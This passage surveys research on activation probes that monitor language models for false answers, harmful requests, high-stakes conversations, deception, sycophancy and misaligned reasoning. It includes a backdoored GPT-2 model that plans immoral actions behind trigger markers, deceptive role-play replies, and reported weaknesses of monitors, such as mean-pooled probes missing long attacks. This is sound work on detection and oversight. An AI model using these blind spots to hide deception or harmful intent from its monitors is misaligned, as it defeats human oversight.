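In a model's own reply, the word that determines whether the answer is correct can come long before the end. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of South Carolina. The reply begins "It is Columbia", which answers the question, and continues for another twenty words about the city's government and universities.

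Hadas Orgad and colleagues compared token positions for this kind of text in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025). They trained separate probes on the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the exact answer, the last token of the reply and other positions, and tried every fifth layer from 1 to 31. The exact answer tokens gave the strongest signal. They located these tokens with a language model, which was typically right more than 95% of the time. Luo and colleagues later used GPT-4o for the same task and measured an accuracy of 96.6%.

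Finding the exact answer is the method's weak point. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that this step requires knowing the correct answer, which a monitor doesn't. That seems too strong, because someone can see that "Columbia" is the answer given without knowing whether it is right. They also object that finding the answer in free text usually takes a second language model. This is harder to dismiss, because running a second model for every reply would use far more compute than the probe saves by reading a single token.

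Even at the best token, a probe may rely on different information for different answers. Luo and colleagues tested this on 12 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and four question-answering datasets. They trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, then blocked attention to the question's key words, such as "South Carolina" and "capital". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't.

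Luo and colleagues defined the groups by whether the verdict changed, so scores moved more in the first group, as expected. Their follow-up tests are more informative. When they removed the question and gave the model only its answer, scores changed substantially for question-anchored cases and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. For correct answers, they also replaced the question's key words with those of another question, and the verdict changed significantly more often in question-anchored cases.

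So for some answers, the probe's output depends little on whether the answer fits the question. These answer-anchored cases were less often correct and tended to involve obscure people and places. The probe may partly be detecting that a topic is obscure, which is a useful warning sign but doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build two better detectors. The first combines two probes, each trained on one kind of case, with a third that estimates which kind applies. The second strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question before probing. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3-8B.

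| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| The model's confidence in its least certain token | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Two specialised probes | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Adjusted attention | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

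The specialised probes gained 0.03–0.04 without reading more tokens. Adjusting attention gained 0.05–0.09, but it changes the activations, so the model has to process the text again.

### The end of the first sentence

Models often answer a question in the first sentence of the reply, so Wang and colleagues propose reading the activation at the end of that sentence. This position is close to the exact answer and takes less compute to find, since a few simple rules can locate it. Their probes are small neural networks that read one token, so the results may not hold exactly for linear probes.

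They compared this position with the last token of the reply on five question-answering datasets, with replies of up to 30 tokens. Averaged over the datasets, reading the first sentence improved AUROC for every detection method they tried, including those that don't use a probe. The gain was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct than for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mistral usually stops after one sentence, so the two positions are nearly the same. Llama often keeps writing until it reaches the limit. When asked where a radio station is located, Llama named the Ozark Mountains and then repeated itself until the reply was cut off.

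Wang and colleagues also measured how well Llama's activations for right and wrong answers separate. One measure, which compares the spread between the two groups with the spread within them, rose 8- to 21-fold, though from values very close to zero. The other, based on whether each answer lies closer to its own group than to the other, rose on four datasets and fell slightly on HotpotQA.

The rule can fail when a model corrects itself. In another example, the question was whether two American film directors had the same nationality. Llama's reply began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". A probe at the end of the first sentence would judge the initial "No" instead of the final answer. It would also miss the final answer whenever a model reasons before answering. The rule suits short factual replies, and a monitor for longer ones would need another way to find the conclusion.

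### Labelling the false words

A probe can also be trained to find the tokens that make a statement false. *Try training token-level probes*, a write-up of a brief research sprint, describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. A smaller Claude model then marked the tokens that made the wrong answers false. In the wrong answer "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London," "London" should get the label 1 and every other token 0.

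The author trained logistic regression on these labels and compared it with three simpler designs. A probe on the average activation and a probe on the last token did about equally well. A probe that gave every token the label of its whole answer did badly, as we would expect, because "Located on the Seine River" appears in both the right and the wrong answer.

The token-level probe mostly gave high scores to the false words and low scores to everything else. It also classified whole answers better than the averaging probe, although it learned from only 114 labelled statements and the averaging probe learned from more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, so the difference may be partly due to chance. The token-level probe made mistakes on numbers and on names that span several tokens, and it worked only somewhat on statements in a new format.

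This way of labelling could be valuable for a monitor that reads every token but can act on only one, and so needs to know which claim to check. However, Claude wrote the answers, so the probe can't have learned anything about Qwen's intention to lie. Also, some words become false only because of what follows. In "The human heart has two chambers", the mistake is "two", but this can't be determined until the model reaches "chambers". A detector that runs while the model is writing would have to wait or revise its score.

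### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe finds informative tokens without needing a label for each one. They call it sAwMIL, short for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations in which only a few matter. It also has a third verdict, "neither", for statements about which the model has no information. Training a probe for "true" works as follows:

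1. Put each statement's activations in a bag. Label the bag positive if the statement is true, and negative if it is false or neither.
2. Train a linear classifier on the bags. It looks for a direction along which at least one token in every positive bag scores high and all tokens in negative bags score low.
3. Score every token in the positive bags. Keep the label "positive" only for the highest-scoring tokens that are also in the decisive part of the statement, such as "Latvia". Label all other tokens negative.
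4. Discard the bags and train an ordinary linear classifier on the individual tokens with their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for "false" and "neither", then turn the three scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), with z_k = α_k g_k + β_k

Here g_k is the score of probe k, and α_k and β_k are numbers fitted to the data. If z is 2 for true, −0.5 for false and 0 for neither, the probabilities are 82%, 7% and 11%.

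The last step, conformal prediction, replaces the probe's single label with a set of possible labels. It uses held-out examples to make the set large enough to contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee applies only to new statements of the same kind as the held-out ones. The result is confident if the set has one label and undecided if it has several.

They tested the method on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The statements were about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For statements that were neither true nor false, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

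Probes trained on the last token with only the labels "true" and "false" did moderately well on that token, but much worse when the highest score among all tokens was used. They also often classified statements about the invented places as true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL did well in both settings and transferred best to new topics. But a simpler probe, trained on the last token with all three labels, did about as well as sAwMIL when applied only to the last token. So on familiar topics, most of the improvement seems to come from the third label, not from reading more tokens. Training on every token helped when the probe was applied to every token or to a new topic.

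The "neither" category has a weakness that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad partly acknowledge. Invented names are unusual strings of letters, so the probe may have learned to spot odd names. Real gaps in a model's knowledge, such as facts about a small town that rarely appeared in its training data, might produce quite different activations.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites inside the model, because the directions of the "true" and "false" probes are far from opposite, but the third category, "neither", could produce this result on its own. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" statements at (0, 1), so that true and false are exact opposites. The linear classifier that best separates true statements from the other two groups has direction (1, −1), because it must also separate them from the "neither" statements. The classifier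 for false statements has direction (−1, −1), which is at right angles to the first.

### HIDE and its token curve

Few papers on truthfulness vary the number of tokens. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) does, although its method, HIDE, is not a linear probe and has no trained weights. HIDE measures the statistical dependence between the activations of the prompt and those of the answer, on the theory that a made-up answer depends less on the question.

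HIDE uses a keyword tool to choose n important tokens from the prompt and n from the answer, and takes their activations from a middle layer. It then computes the similarity of every pair of chosen prompt tokens, exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²), and does the same for the answer tokens. The score is

(1/n²) · [ tr(K_X K_Y) + (1ᵀK_X 1)(1ᵀK_Y 1)/n² − (2/n) 1ᵀK_X K_Y 1 ]

where K_X and K_Y are the tables of similarities for the prompt and the answer, with zeros on the diagonal, tr adds up the diagonal of a table, and 1 is a column of ones. A low score counts as a sign of hallucination.

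Chatterjee and colleagues tested their method, HIDE, with different token budgets on SQuAD and Natural Questions, using Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. A budget of 20 means up to 20 tokens from each side, or up to 40 in total. AUROC rose clearly between 5 and 10 tokens and changed little beyond 15–20. It levelled off sooner on Natural Questions, where answers are shorter. With the usual budget of 20, HIDE reached an AUROC of about 0.80 on SQuAD and 0.79 on Natural Questions for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but only 0.62 on TriviaQA.

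It is tempting to take 15–20 tokens as a general guideline, but the curve may mostly reflect the length of the answers. HIDE can't choose more tokens than the answer contains, so n is the length of the answer or the budget, whichever is smaller, unless the prompt is shorter still. If all the similarities are close to 1, the formula reduces to

(n − 1)/n²

which is 0.25 for two tokens, 0.16 for five, 0.09 for ten and about 0.05 for twenty. The activations no longer matter. This appears to be close to what happens in practice. Chatterjee and colleagues found that HIDE worked about equally well for every γ from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁹, two activations would have to be more than 3,000 units apart for their similarity to fall below 0.99, which is far more than is typical in Llama-3-8B.

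Their average threshold of 0.12 would then flag every answer of eight tokens or more. It would also flag every one-token answer, because those always score zero. They acknowledge this fault and give the correct answer "Greece" as an example. Length could still predict their labels quite well, because they count an answer as correct if it closely matches a short reference answer, and a rambling answer rarely does. The shape of the curve also fits this explanation. With a budget of 5, all answers of five or more tokens get nearly the same score, while with a budget of 20, scores can differ for lengths up to 20. Comparing the method with answer length alone would show how much the activations add.

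### Does the signal depend on familiar wording?

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection to truth probes, arguing that true and false statements are easy to separate only when they resemble the language model's training text. If so, a probe could work well on neat test sentences but fail on messy real ones.

They altered statements from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negation, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity is higher for wording that is rare in that data. They then trained and tested new probes on each kind of altered statement, reading only the last token. A low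 score therefore means that the information was harder to read, not just that an existing probe failed to transfer.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements. As perplexity rose, the scores fell by similar amounts for linear probes and small neural networks. Asking the model directly was even less robust. The decline was just as steep on exam questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so it can't be explained by the model not knowing the facts.

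Resemblance to the training text can't fully explain the drop in AUROC. AUROC barely fell for Gemma-3-4B and fell most for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model. Translation lowered it considerably without making the text less predictable for the model, and probes were no more robust on topics with more familiar wording.

Haller and colleagues found that negation did not reduce the accuracy of the small neural networks. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, and critics took that as evidence that the probes didn't detect truth. Haller and colleagues' result suggests that the activations did contain information about truth, but the earlier probes had learned the wrong direction. Marks and Tegmark's results support this, since adding negated statements to the training data improved their probes' performance on other negated statements.

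The alterations may also have removed the evidence or changed its position. A typo in "Latvia" can make a statement unclear even to a human reader, and translation programs make mistakes. Yoda's word order can turn our example into "In Canada, the city of Chicago is", which moves the decisive word, "Canada", away from the end. Stray punctuation can change which token comes last. Haller and colleagues did not try averaging across tokens or reading the decisive word, so part of the decline may come from reading a single token in a fixed place.

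### Averaging on new kinds of questions

No one seems to have tested whether more tokens would help with typos and odd word order, but there is good evidence about a related problem, using a probe on questions unlike those in its training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct. Most were small neural networks, and linear probes could be substantially less robust, depending on how they were trained.

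Their score measures how well a probe ranks answers from doubtful to reliable. They discard the most doubtful answers first and track the quality of the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. The table gives averages for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on three question-answering datasets. "Mixed" means training on a range of other datasets, some of them for the same task. "Different task" means training on one task and testing on another, such as training on summaries and testing on questions.

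| Tokens read | Same dataset | Mixed | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the response | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last token of the response | 0.57 | about 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Random token of the response | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Average of prompt and response | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Averaging over the response's tokens and reading only its last token work equally well on familiar data, but averaging does much better on a different task. Reading a random token is far worse than reading the last one on familiar data, but about as good across the two kinds of new data, with an average of 0.22 compared with 0.20 for the last token. The last token may carry signals about how a particular kind of answer ends, which would help the probe on one dataset and mislead it on another.

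More tokens help only if they belong to the response. Including the prompt lowered the score on familiar data from 0.58 to 0.33, presumably because the prompt contains many tokens and comes before the answer being judged.

These probes are unreliable on new data even when they average across the response. For short answers from Llama, the standard probe, which averages activations across the response at a middle layer, scored 0.63 on familiar data but only 0.26–0.46 on the four kinds of new data. A simple baseline that needs no training, the probability the model gave to its own answer, scored 0.57. For long answers, both methods were close to chance on new data. The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers graded the answers. When a language model graded them, the probe kept 71% of its score for short answers on different tasks, compared with 56% under the standard automatic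 measure.

Linear probes still did well when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately, so the activations still contained information about correctness. But the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones changed between datasets. More varied training data is therefore likely to matter more than a larger token budget.

The choice of layer also mattered more than the number of tokens. On different tasks, switching from the last layer to a middle one raised the score from −0.05 to 0.25, nearly twice the gain from averaging over all the response's tokens instead of reading only the last one.

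## Harmful requests, deception and misaligned text

A correct answer to a chemistry question can help someone make a weapon, so a truth probe can't replace a harm probe. Alignment papers also differ in what they label, from a single sentence to an entire model.

| Label | What it applies to | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | A conversation | Often all over the conversation |
| Request for help with a cyberattack | A prompt | Sometimes in one short passage |
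| Help with a weapon | A request and its reply | Often in several passages |
| Deception | A reply in its context | In the reply and in the text before it |
| Sycophancy | A reply in its context | In the user's claim and the words that answer it |
| Harmful statement | A sentence | In the whole sentence |
| Misaligned reasoning | The steps before an answer | Mostly in the early steps, in one small model |
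| Narrow fine-tuning | A model | In its activations on unrelated text |

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues call a conversation high-stakes if what the model says or does could have serious consequences. The label covers dangerous requests, but also ordinary questions about investments or a medical problem. A high score means the conversation deserves attention, even if nobody in it has bad intentions.

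GPT-4o wrote the training texts. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words, so the researchers had it generate situations first and then write user messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. They removed texts that had moderate stakes, that GPT-4o could not classify with confidence, or that a word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor".

The researchers tested the probes on six other datasets with over 6,000 conversations and documents, including medical texts and records of models using software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous cases, so a monitor in real use would face harder cases than the probes did in these tests.

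With a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, the probe would correctly flag 430 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 990, so fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter. When they sent a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B only the 40% of conversations for which the probe's predictions were least certain, the average AUROC was the same as when Llama classified every conversation.

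A single word can cause even a probe that reads the whole conversation to misclassify it. In one test, a user asked whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through an emergency exit. The attention probe classified this as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the target setting to the training data clearly improved the probes, and with more, they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The three best pooling rules performed similarly, so anyone already using one would probably gain more from labelling such conversations than from trying another rule.

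### A short request in a very long prompt

Google DeepMind's monitors for cyberattack requests have to handle prompts of up to about a million tokens. At that length, averaging the token scores dilutes a short request almost completely, and taking the maximum is likely to pick up a stray high score from harmless text.

Kramár and colleagues measured both effects on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes on short prompts only, then tested them on long prompts that were mostly code, some of which contained a harmful request. The overall error in the table is an average over nine test sets, weighted so that a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

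| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attack prompts missed | Short attack prompts missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 99.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 10.0% | 3.5% |
| Sum of each head's maximum | 7.8% | 0.4% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.6% |
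| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 9.4% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 13.4% | 16.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 11.4% | 3.7% |

The mean-pooled probe missed nearly every long attack but caught 86% of the short ones. The two rules that take a maximum over the whole prompt caught almost all the long attacks but raised many more false alarms. A version with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

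For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose the maximum of attention-weighted windows, which averages over only ten tokens at a time. This probe isn't linear, because a small neural network transforms each activation first. But the ordinary attention probe in the table uses such a network too, and it still missed 88% of the long attacks, so the pooling rule seems to account for most of the improvement on long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked as well, but cost 22 times as much.

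Reading only the last token doesn't reliably avoid the problem either. *Before the Last Token* (ICML 2026) reports that safety probes that do this can miss evidence at earlier tokens.

The chosen probe had a somewhat higher overall error than prompted Flash and Pro, but a lower one than Flash Lite. Its error bars overlap with those of the better language models, and it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It missed half as many long attacks as Flash, but the difference seems to be only seven prompts out of about 231. On attacks over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%.

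The two methods can also be combined by using the probe for clear cases and Flash for those with intermediate probe scores. When Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty is again large. Google now uses probes based on this work in its Gemini products.

### Evidence from several windows

A biologist's harmless question may contain the same technical terms as a request for help with a biological weapon. A probe that relies on its few highest-scoring tokens can raise a false alarm over such terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, try to prevent this by changing how they train the probe:

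1. Score every token and average the scores in each window of 16 neighbouring tokens.
2. Take the eight windows with the highest averages, and use the mean of these eight as the score for the whole exchange.
3. For harmless exchanges only, add a penalty when the window averages z̄_t differ from one another:

Σ p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ p_t

Here p_t is a weight that grows with z̄_t, and μ is the weighted average of all the windows. The penalty trains the probe to avoid isolated peaks in harmless text. He and colleagues leave it out for harmful exchanges, where a request and the later details may be far apart. Applying the penalty to those exchanges made detection worse.

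Suppose one technical term in a harmless exchange scores 8 and all other tokens score 0, while a harmful exchange has 30 consecutive tokens that each score 2. The maximum token score wrongly ranks the harmless exchange higher, at 8 against 2. The eight-window score ranks them correctly, at 0.5 for the harmless exchange and 2 for the harmful one.

In this example, however, taking the highest 16-token average would give the same two scores. A new window starts at every token, so 16 overlapping windows contain the technical term, and the top eight can all come from that one term. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, so requiring eight is a weaker condition than it sounds. The penalty may do more than this requirement to suppress isolated peaks.

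He and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. In tests on biological weapons, they report that it raised the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% over strong earlier probes that also score text as it appears. AUROC rose from 0.974 to about 0.982, closing 31% of the gap to a perfect score. One of the two biology test sets takes its harmful exchanges from safety testing and its harmless ones from ordinary chats, so differences in style could make that set easier for every probe.

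The advantage nearly disappeared on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes datasets. On a version of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates, the gain over the closest earlier method was 0.3–1.1 percentage points, and the new method trailed the best simpler probe by up to 1.4 points. Exchanges in these datasets average about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the weapons datasets. In addition, He and colleagues think the high-stakes label is less precise. Their method therefore looks most useful for long technical conversations.

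They also found that probes worked better on attention or MLP outputs than on the residual stream, which most of the other probes use. Their probe joins these outputs from all layers, so it reads far more numbers per token than a one-layer probe.

### Deceptive replies

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to Bajwa and Poesio, who reuse the method, the two versions in each training pair differ only in the system prompt, as in the earlier Pluto example. Each reply is a true statement with its last five words removed. The model could still finish it truthfully or deceptively, so the difference in activations between the two versions should reflect whether the model is set to continue truthfully or deceptively.

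The probe uses logistic regression and averages its scores over all the tokens of a new reply. In Bajwa and Poesio's version, though, the median training example has only six probed tokens.

The Roleplaying test has 371 scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, each with an honest and a deceptive reply. The Apollo probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio's version, on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.706.

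They also compared pooling rules on three behaviours using the same model. The table gives the AUROC on test sets that differ from the training data.

| Test set | Difference of means, last token | Difference of means, mean | Logistic regression, last token | Logistic regression, mean | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, real conversations | 0.687 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
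| Deception, AI Liar | 0.959 | 0.992 | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, Roleplaying | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| Sycophancy, arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

Averaging helped for high stakes, as it did for McKenzie and colleagues. For sycophancy, the last token worked better because the two possible replies differ in only one token near the end, and averaging dilutes that difference with the tokens they share. For example, when a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, the model replies either "I think 18 - 12 = 5" or "I think 18 - 12 = 6". An attention probe can learn to put more weight on the answer. In one geography example, it put 38% of its total weight on the token with the answer.

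For deception, averaging across tokens clearly improved logistic regression but made little difference to the other method on Roleplaying, where the confidence intervals overlap. Even within one model, neither the last token nor the average is best for every alignment task.

The high scores on AI Liar call for caution, partly because the set has only 54 examples. The two versions in each pair contain exactly the same reply. In one pair, a salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. Whether this is a lie depends on the system prompt, which the probe doesn't read directly. But the deceptive version of the prompt also tells the model that it needs a high reward and will get one for making the sale. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the incentive in the activations rather than the deception.

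A probe with a respectable AUROC can still miss most positive cases when few false alarms are allowed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attention probe for high stakes caught 94% of positive cases in held-out data similar to its training set, but only 7% in real conversations. On Roleplaying, the best probe caught 8% of the deceptive replies at the same rate.

Bajwa and Poesio suggest that their probes did worse than earlier ones because their model was smaller, but for detecting high stakes this is probably not the whole explanation. They report an AUROC of 0.755 for their probe and about 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe on the same conversations. The averages they quote from McKenzie and colleagues differ far less by model size, at 0.887 for an 8B model and 0.916 for a 70B model. Training differences may also matter, since Bajwa and Poesio used only part of the original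 training data and left out the chat template's formatting tokens.

The definition of lying is another problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, including Apollo's, on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, because a user would read the same false claim whether or not the model was playing a character. Someone could reasonably object that a model isn't lying when it stays in character.

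Their dataset has 8,916 replies from two Gemma models and a Llama model. In its basic form, every false reply follows a system prompt that describes a character, and every true reply follows an ordinary one. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which kind of prompt came before the reply, even if it read only the reply's tokens. So the researchers also placed both kinds of reply after the same character prompt. Many probes failed to separate true replies from false, especially in this version.

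To find out why, they built three tests that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The probe compares "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The other two tests use false answers that the model finds likely, and a character's false beliefs. Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. If a probe has learned to detect whether the model followed instructions, reading more of the reply won't make it detect lies instead.

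von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple facts, including answers that conflict with the instructions. It passed all three tests and did best on the characters. This supports the idea that better training data can fix some of these failures. But the researchers designed the probe after seeing what had gone wrong, so it still needs testing on confusions that they didn't anticipate.

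### Harmful and safe statements

A few studies look for harm in single sentences. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used pairs of statements such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". They added "Yes" or "No" to each and, in causal models, read only the last token.

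Their linear probe learns without labels for which statements are harmful. For each statement, it gives one probability to the version with "Yes" and another to the version with "No", and training minimises

(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The second pushes at least one of them towards zero, so the probe can't output 0.5 every time. The final score for a statement is (p_yes + 1 − p_no)/2.

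Sadiekh and colleagues also check whether the probe treats the two statements in a pair as opposites. They calculate a contradiction index,

p_yes(safe) · p_yes(harmful) + p_no(safe) · p_no(harmful)

If the "Yes" probabilities are 0.9 for the safe statement and 0.1 for the harmful one, and the "No" probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, the index is 0.18. A probe that always answers 0.5 has an index of 0.5, and one that strongly accepts both statements has an index close to 1.

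The 16 models tested had between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy reached 75% in 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. One token can therefore be enough for this task, but accuracy depends heavily on the model and layer.

As a control, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average in the larger models, whereas direct negations and freer rewordings differed by only 0.07. The probe's output thus depends on what "not" means and is fairly stable across wordings.

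The probe may be detecting falsehood rather than harm. Harmful stereotypes are usually also false, and earlier researchers developed this training method to find what a model treats as true. A better test would include true but harmful statements, such as accurate instructions for making a poison.

### Misaligned reasoning without words

Some experimental models reason by feeding their last activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a token at each step. Nobody can read this reasoning as text, so a monitor would have to work with the activations.

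Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to reason in this way about everyday moral choices. The training also gave the model a hidden behaviour that depends on two markers in the prompt. The first marker alone makes the model reason towards an immoral action but still give a moral answer. The second has no effect alone, but when both are present, the answer becomes immoral too.

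The model mostly behaved as intended, giving moral answers 94% of the time without markers, 92% with the first marker, 94% with the second and 12% with both. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the known labels about 92% of the time.

Ramjee trained a separate linear probe on each of six reasoning vectors to distinguish prompts with both markers from prompts with only the second. The model's answers differ between these two groups. Ramjee then tested whether the probes transferred to distinguishing prompts with only the first marker from prompts with neither, where nearly all the answers are moral. If the probes still worked, they couldn't simply be predicting an immoral answer.

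| Reasoning vector | Accuracy on the pair used for training | Accuracy on the transfer test | AUROC on the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 97.2% | 89.4% | 0.951 |
| 2nd | 96.8% | 84.7% | 0.922 |
| 3rd | 95.1% | 78.3% | 0.874 |
| 4th | 93.4% | 71.2% | 0.803 |
| 5th | 91.2% | 64.8% | 0.724 |
| 6th | 88.7% | 58.3% | 0.651 |

Ramjee describes transfer accuracy as above 88% throughout, but this is true only of the pair used for training. On the transfer test, the probe was by far the most accurate on the first vector and only slightly better than guessing on the last. In ordinary text, by contrast, later activations often carry more information. Ramjee suggests that the model forms an immoral plan early and then drops it as it prepares a moral answer. A monitor that read only the last vector would miss most of these cases.

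The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the probe may be detecting the first marker itself. In both comparisons, that marker is present in every positive example and absent from every negative one, and attention can carry information about it into the first reasoning vector. The decline would then show this information fading. A useful control would be another marker with no link to immoral reasoning.

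The result is therefore a good reason to check early positions, but it is weak evidence about how a large model would hide a plan. Ramjee also notes that naturally arising misalignment may look different from a deliberately implanted behaviour. The study doesn't test whether combining several vectors works better than reading the first alone.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often create misaligned models for experiments by fine-tuning them on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that traces of such training can be visible in a model's activations on the first few tokens of texts on unrelated topics.

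One study examined 33 models fine-tuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. For each one, the researchers ran 10,000 random web texts through the fine-tuned model and the original, and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the first five token positions. They averaged the differences over all the texts, separately for each position, without training a probe. To interpret the averages, they translated them into words and also added them to the model's activations to see what it would write.

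For example, a model that had learned false facts about baking produced words about cooking. Depending on the model, 20–80% of the 20 strongest words at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. An AI agent with this information and five prompts identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to activations identified it in 39%.

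Six of the models had learned to give risky or harmful advice, which also made them misbehave on other topics. The agent reliably recognised the bad training data or the strange behaviour in three of the six, using only the traces and without prompting the models.

Minder and colleagues compare two models on the same token, so the difference comes from fine-tuning. Even a start marker, which is useless to a text probe, can therefore be informative. When they looked at up to 128 positions, the later ones generally contained less information.

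The method needs the original model for comparison, and it uses five positions in each of 10,000 texts, which gives 50,000 pairs of activations. The result therefore doesn't mean that a probe could recognise a misaligned model from five tokens of one text.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When every fine-tuning text is about the same topic, a model can improve its predictions by always representing that topic, even where it is irrelevant. In three small models, they replaced the relevant part of the activations with its value in the original model. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning texts in all three models and improved predictions on unrelated text in two.

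Adding one ordinary web text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. But the added texts also made the false facts harder for some models to learn. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. A model that became misaligned through varied training might therefore show nothing unusual in its first few tokens, and tests on narrowly fine-tuned models may overstate how well detectors would work in practice.

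## Reading before the text is complete

A monitor can stop a harmful reply, or pass a hard question to a stronger model, only if its probe produces a prediction before the reply ends. In these cases, the number of tokens the model has processed matters as much as the number the probe reads.

Sometimes the property a probe is looking for is already in the text. If the second sentence of a long message asks for help with a cyberattack, a probe can detect the request there, whatever follows. But before the model answers, a probe can only predict whether the answer will be correct, for instance from how hard the question is.

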